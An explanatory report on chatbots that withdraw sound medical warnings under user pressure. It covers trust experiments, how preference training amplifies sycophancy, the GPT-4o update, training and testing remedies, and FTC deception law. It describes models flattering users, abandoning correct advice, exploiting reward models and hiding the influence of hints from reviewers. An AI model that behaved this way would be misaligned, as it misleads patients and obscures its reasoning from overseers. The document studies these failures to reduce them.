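People seem to accept poor medical answers about as readily as good ones. In one of three experiments in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 people imagined they were patients and read answers written by doctors or by GPT-3, an early language model, without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to follow each answer. The average was 3.85 for AI answers that physicians had rated low in accuracy, 4.00 for accurate AI answers and 3.68 for the doctors' answers. These differences were not statistically significant.

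The low-accuracy group included answers that three of the four physicians had marked "maybe", so some of them may not have been wrong. Participants were about as inclined to seek medical attention after reading low-accuracy answers (3.66) as after reading the doctors' answers (3.42). A reply like "you will probably be fine" could do more to discourage people from seeking care.

Wrong advice from a model can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only about 65% of the time. Physicians kept it 92% of the time when they judged that no citation supported the model's advice, and 35% when they judged that one did. The citation may not explain the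 whole gap, because physicians who already found the advice convincing may have read the source more generously.

These results would make it harder for a company to call the apixaban user careless for believing a reassuring reply, since even trained physicians gave up a correct answer about a third of the time.

Telling people that advice comes from a machine seems to have little effect on whether they think it should be followed. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* attributed health advice to a nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The label accounted for only about 1% of the variation in whether participants thought the person in the scenario should take the advice.

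### Agreeable replies

A chatbot that withdraws a caveat switches from disagreeing with the user to agreeing, so experiments that compare agreement with disagreement are useful here. In the best-known one, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They had told the chatbot to treat the person's behavior as either justified or unjustified, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

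People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment with 801 people, it made no significant difference whether participants thought a reply came from an AI or a person.

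Nobody checked who actually apologized, and people may respond differently when the question is about a blood thinner rather than a quarrel with a friend. There was also no group that decided without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 participants discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was an ordinary chatbot. Another was instructed to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Participants became less confident in 13.9% of their discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. They also trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less on a five-point scale and found it less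 respectful.

A chatbot that stands firm may make people doubt themselves, as a caveat is meant to, but they seem to like it less. The evidence is shaky, though, because the overall difference in confidence among the four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. If agreement protects people's confidence, the most sycophantic version should also have caused the fewest drops, yet confidence fell in 9.7% of its discussions. People changed their opinions at about the same rate with all four versions.

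The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

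The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this convergence but did not leave people further apart than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users have learned to expect some flattery and discount it, while still picking up useful facts.

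The apixaban user's complaint is that the chatbot gave good advice and then took it back, so the relevant comparison is with the same chatbot keeping its advice. On that comparison, this study supports the user, because extra sycophancy did make a difference. An AI company could cite the study to argue that its users are better off with a sycophantic chatbot than with none, which may well be true but doesn't answer the complaint.

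### When a chatbot reverses itself

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole sequence, but in reverse order. In the study, 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, they read a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry or on a webpage.

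All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, though 40 people in each group may have been too few to detect a modest difference. Drew kept more of its credibility when it corrected itself, with participants rating its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere. One participant said that Drew's willingness to check and correct its own statements made it "appear more honest".

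This result is worrying if it also applies to retractions, because users can't easily tell whether a chatbot is correcting a mistake or abandoning a sound warning. They might read "In that case you will probably be fine" as an honest second thought from an adviser who had listened. But Drew's corrections came with evidence and a request to reflect on it, and a retraction with neither may be less convincing.

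### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would assign people at random to three groups. Everyone would play a patient who bruises easily on a blood thinner and wants to stop taking it. Researchers shouldn't use real patients, because withdrawing a sound warning could hurt them. After the chatbot's first answer, every participant would send the same message saying they had skipped doses before. The percentages in the table are invented for illustration.

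| Group | First answer | Reply to the message | Share who contact the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat kept | Ask your doctor before stopping | Repeats the advice and explains why | 70% |
| Caveat withdrawn | Ask your doctor before stopping | You will probably be fine | 45% |
| No caveat | General information about bruising | You will probably be fine | 40% |

The experiment should measure a decision, because ratings of trust are a poor substitute. Participants could choose to stop at once or to spend ten minutes of their own time on a consultation with a doctor first. To give them a reason to care, they could lose a bonus if their imaginary patient had a stroke.

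The gap between the first two groups, 25 percentage points in this example, is the harm done by the retraction. Comparison with the third group, which never saw a caveat, shows how much of the warning's effect survived. The caveat improved results by 30 points while it stood and by 5 after the chatbot withdrew it, so the retraction removed about five-sixths of the benefit. If the second and third groups did equally well, the reply would have cancelled the warning in much the sense that the court meant in *Love v. Wolf*. The second group could even do worse than the third if people take the reversal as a sign of honesty.

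About 60 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap of 25 percentage points, but detecting a gap of 5 would take roughly 1,500 in each. A small study could therefore show that retracting a warning does harm, but not whether the retracted warning still has some effect.

Before the first answer, researchers should also ask participants which way they are leaning, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. People who already want to stop are the most likely to argue with a caveat, and their results would be the most relevant to someone like the apixaban user.

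### What an average proves about one person

As with the doctors in the drug cases, even a large average effect may not prove one user's case. In the invented results, 55 of every 100 people whose caveat was withdrawn stopped the tablets without contacting a doctor, compared with 30 of every 100 whose caveat stayed in place. If the retraction made nobody more careful, 25 of the 55, or about 45%, stopped because of it. That is too low to show that the retraction "more likely than not" caused a particular user to stop, although it nearly doubled the number who did.

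But 45% is a minimum. Some people may find the reversal suspicious and call the doctor because of it. If 10 in every 100 did so, the retraction must have dissuaded 35 others from calling to produce the same totals, and the chance that it made the difference for any one of the 55 would rise to 64%. The experiment can't show which figure is right, because each participant sees only one version of the conversation.

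Users' messages from before the chatbot backed down can help show whether the retraction changed what they did. Suppose that, among users who had said they would call the doctor that afternoon, 10% stopped without calling when the chatbot kept its caveat and 50% did when it withdrew the caveat. The retraction then made the difference for at least 80% of those who stopped after it. Among users who had said they were stopping anyway, the figures might be 60% and 80%, which would lower that minimum to 25%.

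An average would be more directly useful if a court applied California's prudent-person test from the prescription drug cases. If 70% of people contact a doctor when the caveat stays in place, a company would struggle to argue that no prudent person would have done so. The figure would be better evidence than either side's guess, but it wouldn't settle the question, because ordinary people aren't always prudent.

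## How can a model be trained to keep a warning and still accept good evidence?

The most promising approach is to train a model on pairs of conversations, one where the user objects without good evidence and one where the user has good evidence, and reward it for keeping its warning in the first and accepting the evidence in the second. No published method does this reliably yet. Several make models better at resisting pressure but worse at accepting corrections, so training a model not to retract its apixaban warning could also make it ignore the surgeon.

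### How training can reward reassurance

In preference training, the developer trains a reward model on raters' choices to score replies. The difference between two replies' scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty to keep it from moving too far from its earlier behavior.

Suppose a user says, "I've skipped doses before and was fine," and 60% of raters prefer a reply that reassures the user over one that keeps the advice to call the doctor. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for turning preferences into scores, the reassuring reply scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

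In the standard version of the last step, the final probability of a reply is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). A large β keeps the assistant close to its earlier behavior, and a small β lets the reward change that behavior more. If the assistant reassured users 20% of the time before training, its odds of reassuring them were 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies those odds by exp(0.41/β).

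| β | Odds multiplied by | Reassures after training, if 20% before | Reassures after training, if 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% | 37% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency in the assistant. By the same arithmetic, if 60% of raters had preferred the careful reply, reassurance would have fallen from 20% to 10% at a β of 0.5, and to less than 1% at 0.1.

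The calculation assumes that the assistant has only these two kinds of reply, that all replies of one kind get the same score, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches its optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version, though their β is the inverse of the one used here. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common form of preference training.)

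Their analysis also shows why it may not be enough for raters to reject the worst replies. Suppose the assistant has ten equally common ways of reassuring the user. Raters prefer nine of them to the careful reply by 60 to 40, but 98% prefer the careful reply to the tenth, which perhaps tells the user to throw the tablets away. On average, the reassuring replies score slightly lower than the careful one. Yet at a β of 0.5, their share would rise from 20% to about 34%, because the assistant would drop the tenth and write more of the other nine.

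Raters do seem to have this preference. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. In their own test, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. This selection increased agreement with users on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

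So the reward models favored the correction on most questions. That is reassuring about simple facts, but a developer can't assume the apixaban question is among them.

### The GPT-4o update

This went wrong in a product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

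The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scored the careful reply about apixaban 0.3 higher than the reassuring one, and the user ratings scored the reassuring one 0.41 higher. With equal weights, the reassuring reply would score 0.11 higher overall, although nobody had decided to reward reassurance. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the changes' effects.

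Thumbs ratings may be especially risky because the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, since users who are mistaken will tend to prefer replies that agree with them. The apixaban user wants to stop the tablets and would probably give the reassuring reply a thumbs-up, and that rating would stay the same even if the user had a stroke two weeks later.

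Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for models that serve people's long-term well-being, and see this focus as a general weakness of preference training. Raters judge a reply as soon as they read it, but regret or progress towards a goal shows up days or weeks later and is much harder to record.

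OpenAI's checks before the release also missed the problem. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Measuring how much people like a model is a poor way to catch sycophancy, because people tend to like sycophantic replies. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over such behavior even when user trials looked good.

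### Pleasing the user or believing the user

Preference training may not fully explain why models give in to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model often does so because it treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight.

Researchers gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. Each question came with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers varied who made the claim. The models followed the user more often than an unnamed third party, but they followed an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than the user. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually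 sided with the source.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, which made little difference. If the models had been agreeing mainly to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. Preference training could still be the cause, since it could have taught the models to overrate what users tell them, whoever sees the answer. That would be harder to fix, because an assistant needs some willingness to believe users. For example, the only evidence of the apixaban user's surgeon is what the user has said.

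The models that gave way least to users were also the least willing to accept suggestions from anyone else. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from a reliable source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and the other half were incorrect. Opus 5 therefore rejected many correct answers. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of the reliable source's suggestions, including the incorrect ones, although a model can't easily tell which are incorrect when it has only the source's word to go on.

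A company that tested only for sycophancy would conclude that Opus 5 was much the better model.

### What a good reply does

A developer has to decide what the assistant should write before rewarding it. After the apixaban user mentions the skipped doses, a good reply might be:

"I'm glad the earlier gaps did no harm, but they're little evidence that a longer one is safe, because most people who stop for a few weeks don't have a stroke. The few who do can be left badly disabled. If a doctor who knows you take apixaban has told you to pause it, I'd like to know, because that would change my answer. Otherwise, it's important to keep taking it and to call your prescriber about the bruising. Bleeding that won't stop needs urgent help."

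This reply explains why the user's objection is weak instead of repeating the first warning word for word, so the user learns something from raising it. It also names information that would change the advice, which gives a user who has seen a surgeon a reason to say so. A small drawback is that a determined user now knows what to make up, but such a user could probably have guessed.

The rules Pulipaka and colleagues wrote for their FIGS test add two useful requirements. The assistant should make its conclusion easy to find, so it shouldn't put "please keep taking it" after several sentences of sympathy. It should also leave the decision to the user. It can advise firmly against stopping, but it shouldn't refuse to help with the bruising until the user promises to take the tablets.

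The reply to the next message should depend on what that message adds.

| The user's next message | What should change | What should stay |
|---|---|---|
| "I know my own body. Just tell me it's OK." | The reply gets shorter and acknowledges the frustration | The advice to call before stopping |
| "My surgeon told me to stop two days before my operation." | The user should follow the surgeon's timing | The need to tell the prescriber and ask when to restart |
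| "My surgeon is a friend of mine and hates pills too." | Very little, because the surgeon has given no instruction | The advice to call before stopping |
| "I forgot to say that I had a stroke last year." | The warning becomes stronger and more urgent | The advice to call before stopping |

A model trained only on the first two rows might learn to drop its warning whenever someone mentions a surgeon. The third row is meant to prevent this, and the fourth to teach the model that new information can also mean the danger is greater.

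### Training on pressure and evidence together

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether a model can learn both to keep a right answer under pressure and to correct a wrong one when given good evidence. They used four downloadable models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one.

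Before any extra training, three of the models gave up 50% to 74% of their correct answers under this mild pressure, while the fourth, Qwen3, gave up 17%. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading the note. When the same note appeared as the user's opinion, the correction rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. This drop would matter to the apixaban user, who can only pass on what the surgeon said.

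The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. On the fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure reduced unsupported changes by 33 points, but it also reduced justified corrections by 49 to 54 points. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept justified corrections led to a smaller reduction in unsupported changes, 26 points, but slightly increased justified corrections.

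Training on both kinds of example didn't always work this well. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, it failed to improve both behaviors together. Qwen3 did worst, with failures on three of the four question sets. Training it only to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four. A developer whose model already resists pressure fairly well could therefore make it worse with examples that help a weaker model.

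In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that separates evidence from pressure. For each question, they wrote two sets of evidence that supported opposite answers and recorded the model's answer to each set without pressure. They then applied pressure by adding claims of authority at three levels of intensity. The model earned a higher reward when its answer under pressure stayed close to its answer to the same evidence without pressure. A model that gave the same answer whatever the evidence would score poorly, because the right answer changed with the evidence. Other parts of the reward penalized vague replies and agreement with the opinion the simulated user was pushing.

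They use a medical example to distinguish evidence from pressure. A user who offers reasoning about how a drug behaves in the body is giving evidence, while one who writes "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure.

The most useful results come from an outside test whose questions suggest a wrong answer. Training reduced sycophantic answers by about 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 71.5% to 55%, so it still followed the wrong suggestion more than half the time. The training didn't help with users' moral judgments, with questions built on a false premise, or when users expressed an emotional stake in an opinion. The last failure is worrying because emotional appeals seemed to work best in the 25-turn arguments that Tang and colleagues staged.

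Some of the paper's other figures are hard to trust. It reports negative values for a score defined to fall between 0 and 1, and one model has identical results on factual and opinion questions. Even with better figures, the design would be limited because it rewards the model for sticking to the answer it gives without pressure. If that answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake.

Neither project trained a model on drug warnings or long conversations, and the models were small. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the evidence was always correct, whereas patients misremember what surgeons tell them.

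### Training for consistent answers

A simpler approach is consistency training, in which the developer asks the model a question, saves its answer, and trains it to give the same answer when the question includes a hint about what the user wants to hear. This needs no raters because the examples come from the model's own answers.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried this on five Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. One version trained the model to write the same words, and another trained it to produce similar internal activity while reading the question. With the first version, Gemma 2 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 80% of the time, up from 70%, and its score on ordinary knowledge questions rose slightly. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 86% to 89%, and its knowledge score fell by about one point.

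The training examples have to come from the model being trained. When the researchers trained Gemini on saved answers from an older, weaker model, Gemini became more sycophantic and its knowledge score dropped from 90% to 66%. A company that reuses an old collection of careful medical answers could do similar damage to a newer model.

Consistency training teaches a model to answer as though the user had never sent certain messages, so its drawbacks depend on which messages the developer treats as irrelevant. "I'd love to stop taking these" shouldn't affect the advice on whether it is safe to stop, so the method suits it well. A message about a surgeon's instructions should affect the advice, and training the model to ignore it would produce the wrong behavior. The developer has to sort the messages first, and messages such as "I've skipped doses before" aren't always easy to classify.

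A model can also learn to hide the user's influence. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that after the standard training, two models mentioned the misleading hint much less often when they still followed it. An assistant that writes "since you've been fine before, you'll probably be fine" at least tells the user why it is confident. If it wrote only "you'll probably be fine", the user might think it had consulted the medical evidence, and anyone reviewing the transcript would find the mistake harder to explain.

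Imran and colleagues' alternative rewards the model for choosing the hinted answer no more often than it would without the hint, and leaves the rest of the reply alone. If a model picks the wrong answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it, training pushes the 40% towards 5%. On kinds of hint absent from training, this method reduced sycophancy at least as well as the standard method and mostly preserved the models' openness about the hint. The standard method made one model more sycophantic on the only kind of hint that spanned several messages, which is the kind most like a user's objection.

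The new method's drawback is its computing time. It worked with only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for the standard method, but it needed 128 answers to each version of every question, or 16,384 in all.

### Changing what earns a reward

A developer could also change how replies are rated, for example by giving raters new instructions, showing them the drug's label beside the two replies, or having people other than the user do the rating. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, these changes would not have to sway many raters. If raters went from preferring reassurance 60 to 40 to preferring the careful reply 55 to 45, the share of reassuring replies at a β of 0.1 would end at about 3% instead of 94%.

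No published experiment appears to have measured how such instructions affect an assistant's warnings. The instructions would also need careful wording, because raters told to prefer the reply that keeps the warning would mark down an assistant for listening to the surgeon. It would be better to ask raters whether anything in the user's message justified the change in advice.

If the raters' bias remains, the developer can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large a penalty for agreeing with a false belief must be, at minimum, to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example with two replies, the minimum penalty equals the score gap of 0.41 and would keep reassurance at 20%. Doubling the penalty would reduce reassurance to 10% at a β of 0.5.

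This penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs training questions with known answers and a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a model under training may exploit a detector's mistakes. For example, it could learn to write "only you can decide whether a short break is right for you", which encourages stopping without explicitly agreeing to it. They proved that their correction is the smallest possible but did not train a model with it. They do cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

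Even careful filtering of the training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models trained on filtered data still became sycophantic, and conclude that no fix at the training stage is established yet.

### Scoring whole conversations

A retraction happens over several messages, so one option is to reward the model for a whole conversation instead of a single reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. A model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, a reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score became the reward. The trained model still learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, using the same tricks as when it was trained on single replies. Adding penalties for those tricks helped in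 both settings.

This isn't surprising, because an average of biased scores is still biased. With the 0.41 gap from earlier, an assistant that reassured the apixaban user in only the last of four replies would add about 0.1 to its average score. One that reassured the user in the last three would add about 0.3. Averaging could therefore reward an assistant for giving in sooner.

A score for the whole conversation would have to measure something the individual scores leave out. It could check at the end whether the assistant had ever told the user that stopping apixaban was safe, and whether it had used any relevant facts the user supplied. It still wouldn't measure later outcomes, such as regret, as Anderson and colleagues want developers to do. As they point out, feedback on those outcomes is sparse and noisy, so training tends to drift back towards whatever is easy to measure. In the apixaban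 case, that feedback would also arrive too late to help the patient.

### Changing the model from the inside

Some researchers have tried to find and switch off the parts of a model that make it give in to pressure. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of the billions of weights, or adjustable numbers, in each of two small models. Setting these weights to zero made the models clearly less sycophantic, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, and barely affected their reading, factual knowledge or coding.

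But the altered models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when the correction was right. The researchers then repeated the search using only examples of models learning from reliable sources, and about a third of the weights it found were also in the original set. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and learning from reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

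Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap in their four models. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it answers. The patterns for giving way to pressure and for accepting evidence pointed in similar directions, so the researchers removed the shared part of each before using it. The number of setups that helped the models accept evidence without making them more sycophantic rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. In one of the better results, Llama 3.1 gave way 9 points less often and accepted evidence 2 to 5 points more often. They tested this on only one set of questions and call it a preliminary exploration.

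These methods are useful for understanding the problem, but they look risky as a fix for a medical assistant. A developer who disabled part of a model's ability to learn from users might not notice the damage until a patient mentioned a surgeon and the model failed to take that into account.

### Instructions and time to think

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction against sycophancy to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. FIGS found that strict instructions can make replies cold. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used instructions that mentioned only the user, but the models also became less likely to accept information from reliable sources. Across the four commercial models, the two effects were closely correlated (0.87).

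Instructions can also make a model's answers vaguer. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy often reduced agreement with users' mistakes, by up to 6.5 points. But with their reasoning mode off, DeepSeek and Doubao also moved from a correct answer to an uncertain one in about 21% of cases. A sycophancy test might count "it's hard to say whether stopping is risky" as a success because the assistant hasn't agreed with the user, even though the person taking apixaban would no longer be getting the warning.

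Letting the model reason before it replies seems to help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, giving way and correcting itself behave like one general tendency to change its answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has enough room to reason, they stop behaving as one tendency, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. In the Chinese study, reasoning also reduced the drift from correct answers to uncertain ones, but it didn't consistently stop the models from agreeing with users' mistakes.

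*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more structured version, in which the model writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. For apixaban, it might write that stopping raises the risk of a stroke, cite the drug's label, and rate its confidence as high. After the user mentions the skipped doses, the model can check whether anything it wrote is now wrong. The surgeon's instruction would pass that check because it concerns a planned stop under a doctor's care, which the same label allows.

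This takes extra computing time with every reply, but it doesn't require retraining, and it leaves a record of why the advice changed. The reply might still not follow that record. In the long arguments that Tang and colleagues studied, models sometimes had the right position in their reasoning but left it out of their replies.

### What the developers say they want

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among its rules, as well as rules against lying, for expressing uncertainty, and for providing information without giving regulated advice. These rules cover most of what went wrong in the apixaban conversation, where the second reply gave way to the user, left out the uncertainty that mattered and came close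 to giving medical advice.

Anthropic advises acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. This describes the tone of a good reply well, but it is less helpful when a user is right and their evidence should change the chatbot's advice.

A written rule also does little unless the company tests whether its models follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, and the company later acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests. In March 2026, it published a set of tests for how well its models follow the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

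### Testing for both failures

An assistant that ignores a good reason to change its warning can also hurt people, as the surgeon example shows. Someone who gets several such replies may stop reading the assistant's warnings, including the correct ones. Developers should therefore measure this failure as carefully as they measure retractions.

*Room to Reconsider* recommends that tests report both how often a model corrects itself and how often it caves. Ma and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, as do Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. For warnings, tests would report the retention rate and the share of justified updates that the model makes.

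Reporting only the average of the two figures would hide important differences between models. A model that keeps 98% of its sound warnings but makes only 50% of the changes it should would average 74%, and so would a model that scores 74% on both. The first would be safer for someone looking for permission to stop a blood thinner, and the second would be safer for someone who needs to stop one before an operation.

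Developers also need to know how often users who object have a good reason. Suppose 50 of 1,000 do. The first model would wrongly withdraw 19 warnings and wrongly keep 25, for a total of 44 mistakes. The second would wrongly withdraw 247 and wrongly keep 13, for a total of 260. If half of the users had a good reason, both models would make 260 mistakes. Adding up the mistakes gives each one equal weight, but mistakes about medicines are rarely equally harmful, so doctors should help decide how much each kind matters for a particular drug.

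## What would make a warning in a conversation legally adequate?

A warning in a conversation should count as adequate only if the rest of the conversation has not undercut it by the time the user acts. American deception law already works roughly this way, because it judges the overall impression a company creates rather than each statement separately. It is still unclear whether courts will judge a chatbot's warnings this way when someone is injured. Most new chatbot laws require a notice but do not forbid the chatbot to contradict it.

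### Two ways to judge the same warning

A court could judge the warning alone, asking whether the assistant's first answer stated the danger clearly and whether the user was likely to notice it. The caveat about apixaban would easily meet this test, since it named the risk of stroke and the person to call, and the user noticed it and argued with it. The later reassurance might support another claim, such as one for false information, but under this test the company would have given an adequate warning.

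A court could instead judge the warning together with everything the assistant wrote before the user acted, and ask what a reasonable user would have believed about the danger by then. The table applies both standards to versions of the blood thinner conversation.

| What the user read before acting | Warning judged alone | Warning judged with later replies |
|---|---|---|
| The caveat, repeated after the objection | Adequate | Adequate |
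| The caveat, then "you will probably be fine" | Adequate | Inadequate |
| The caveat, then advice to follow the surgeon's timing | Adequate | Adequate |
| The caveat, the reassurance, then a clear return to the caveat | Adequate | Probably adequate |
| Only "AI can make mistakes" on the screen | Inadequate | Inadequate |

The standards differ only in how they treat a chatbot's retraction of its warning. Judging the warning alone is hard to defend, because it would give a company full credit for a warning its own chatbot retracted a minute later.

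A company could object that its lawyers can approve a label before anyone reads it, but can't approve a reply the model hasn't written yet. The difference is real, but the company can measure how often its model drops a warning and decide whether that rate is acceptable. Reading the whole conversation can also help the company. If the assistant had told the user four times to call the doctor and wavered only the fifth time, a reasonable user would have had good reason to distrust the fifth reply.

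### Net impression

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, quote the FTC's rule that it looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The net impression is the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from the whole advertisement, transaction or course of dealing.

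Companies often argue that a disclaimer corrected whatever was misleading. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1989 in *Removatron v. FTC*, a case about a hair-removal machine whose seller had advertised permanent results and added qualifications. The court held that a disclaimer must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change the claim's apparent meaning, and that anything less leaves readers with "contradictory double meanings". That phrase fits a conversation that contains both a sound caveat and a reassurance.

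In the apixaban conversation the order is reversed, with the caveat first and the reassurance undoing it, but the same test applies. A reasonable user would probably give more weight to the reassurance, because it was newer and seemed to take their history into account.

Net impression has two limits as a standard for warnings. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, although many states have similar laws that let them. And a company can correct a deceptive impression without warning anyone about the danger. Suppose the screen displayed, in large letters, "This assistant often drops sound warnings when you object." A user who read that could not easily claim to have been misled about the assistant, but still wouldn't know that stopping apixaban can cause a stroke. The notice would therefore not be an adequate warning in an injury case.

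### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply these principles to AI companies. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that companies have led people to expect the best answer the technology can give. The commission wrote that companies which steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive people, "absent adequate disclaimers or qualifications" (quoted in Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026).

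According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a disclosure that is "buried in terms of service", or made once and then obscured by later marketing, may not be enough if the net impression is still that the system aims for the best answer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) adds that a disclosure must be more prominent the further the company's practice is from what users expect. On this view, a clause that users accepted at sign-up could do almost nothing to correct a confident reply about their own medicine.

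However, the proposal is about deliberate steering. The commission's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort facts in order to correct what its developers see as historical injustices. The commission treats hallucinations separately because they come from the limits of the technology. A company may still be liable for misrepresenting how often they happen.

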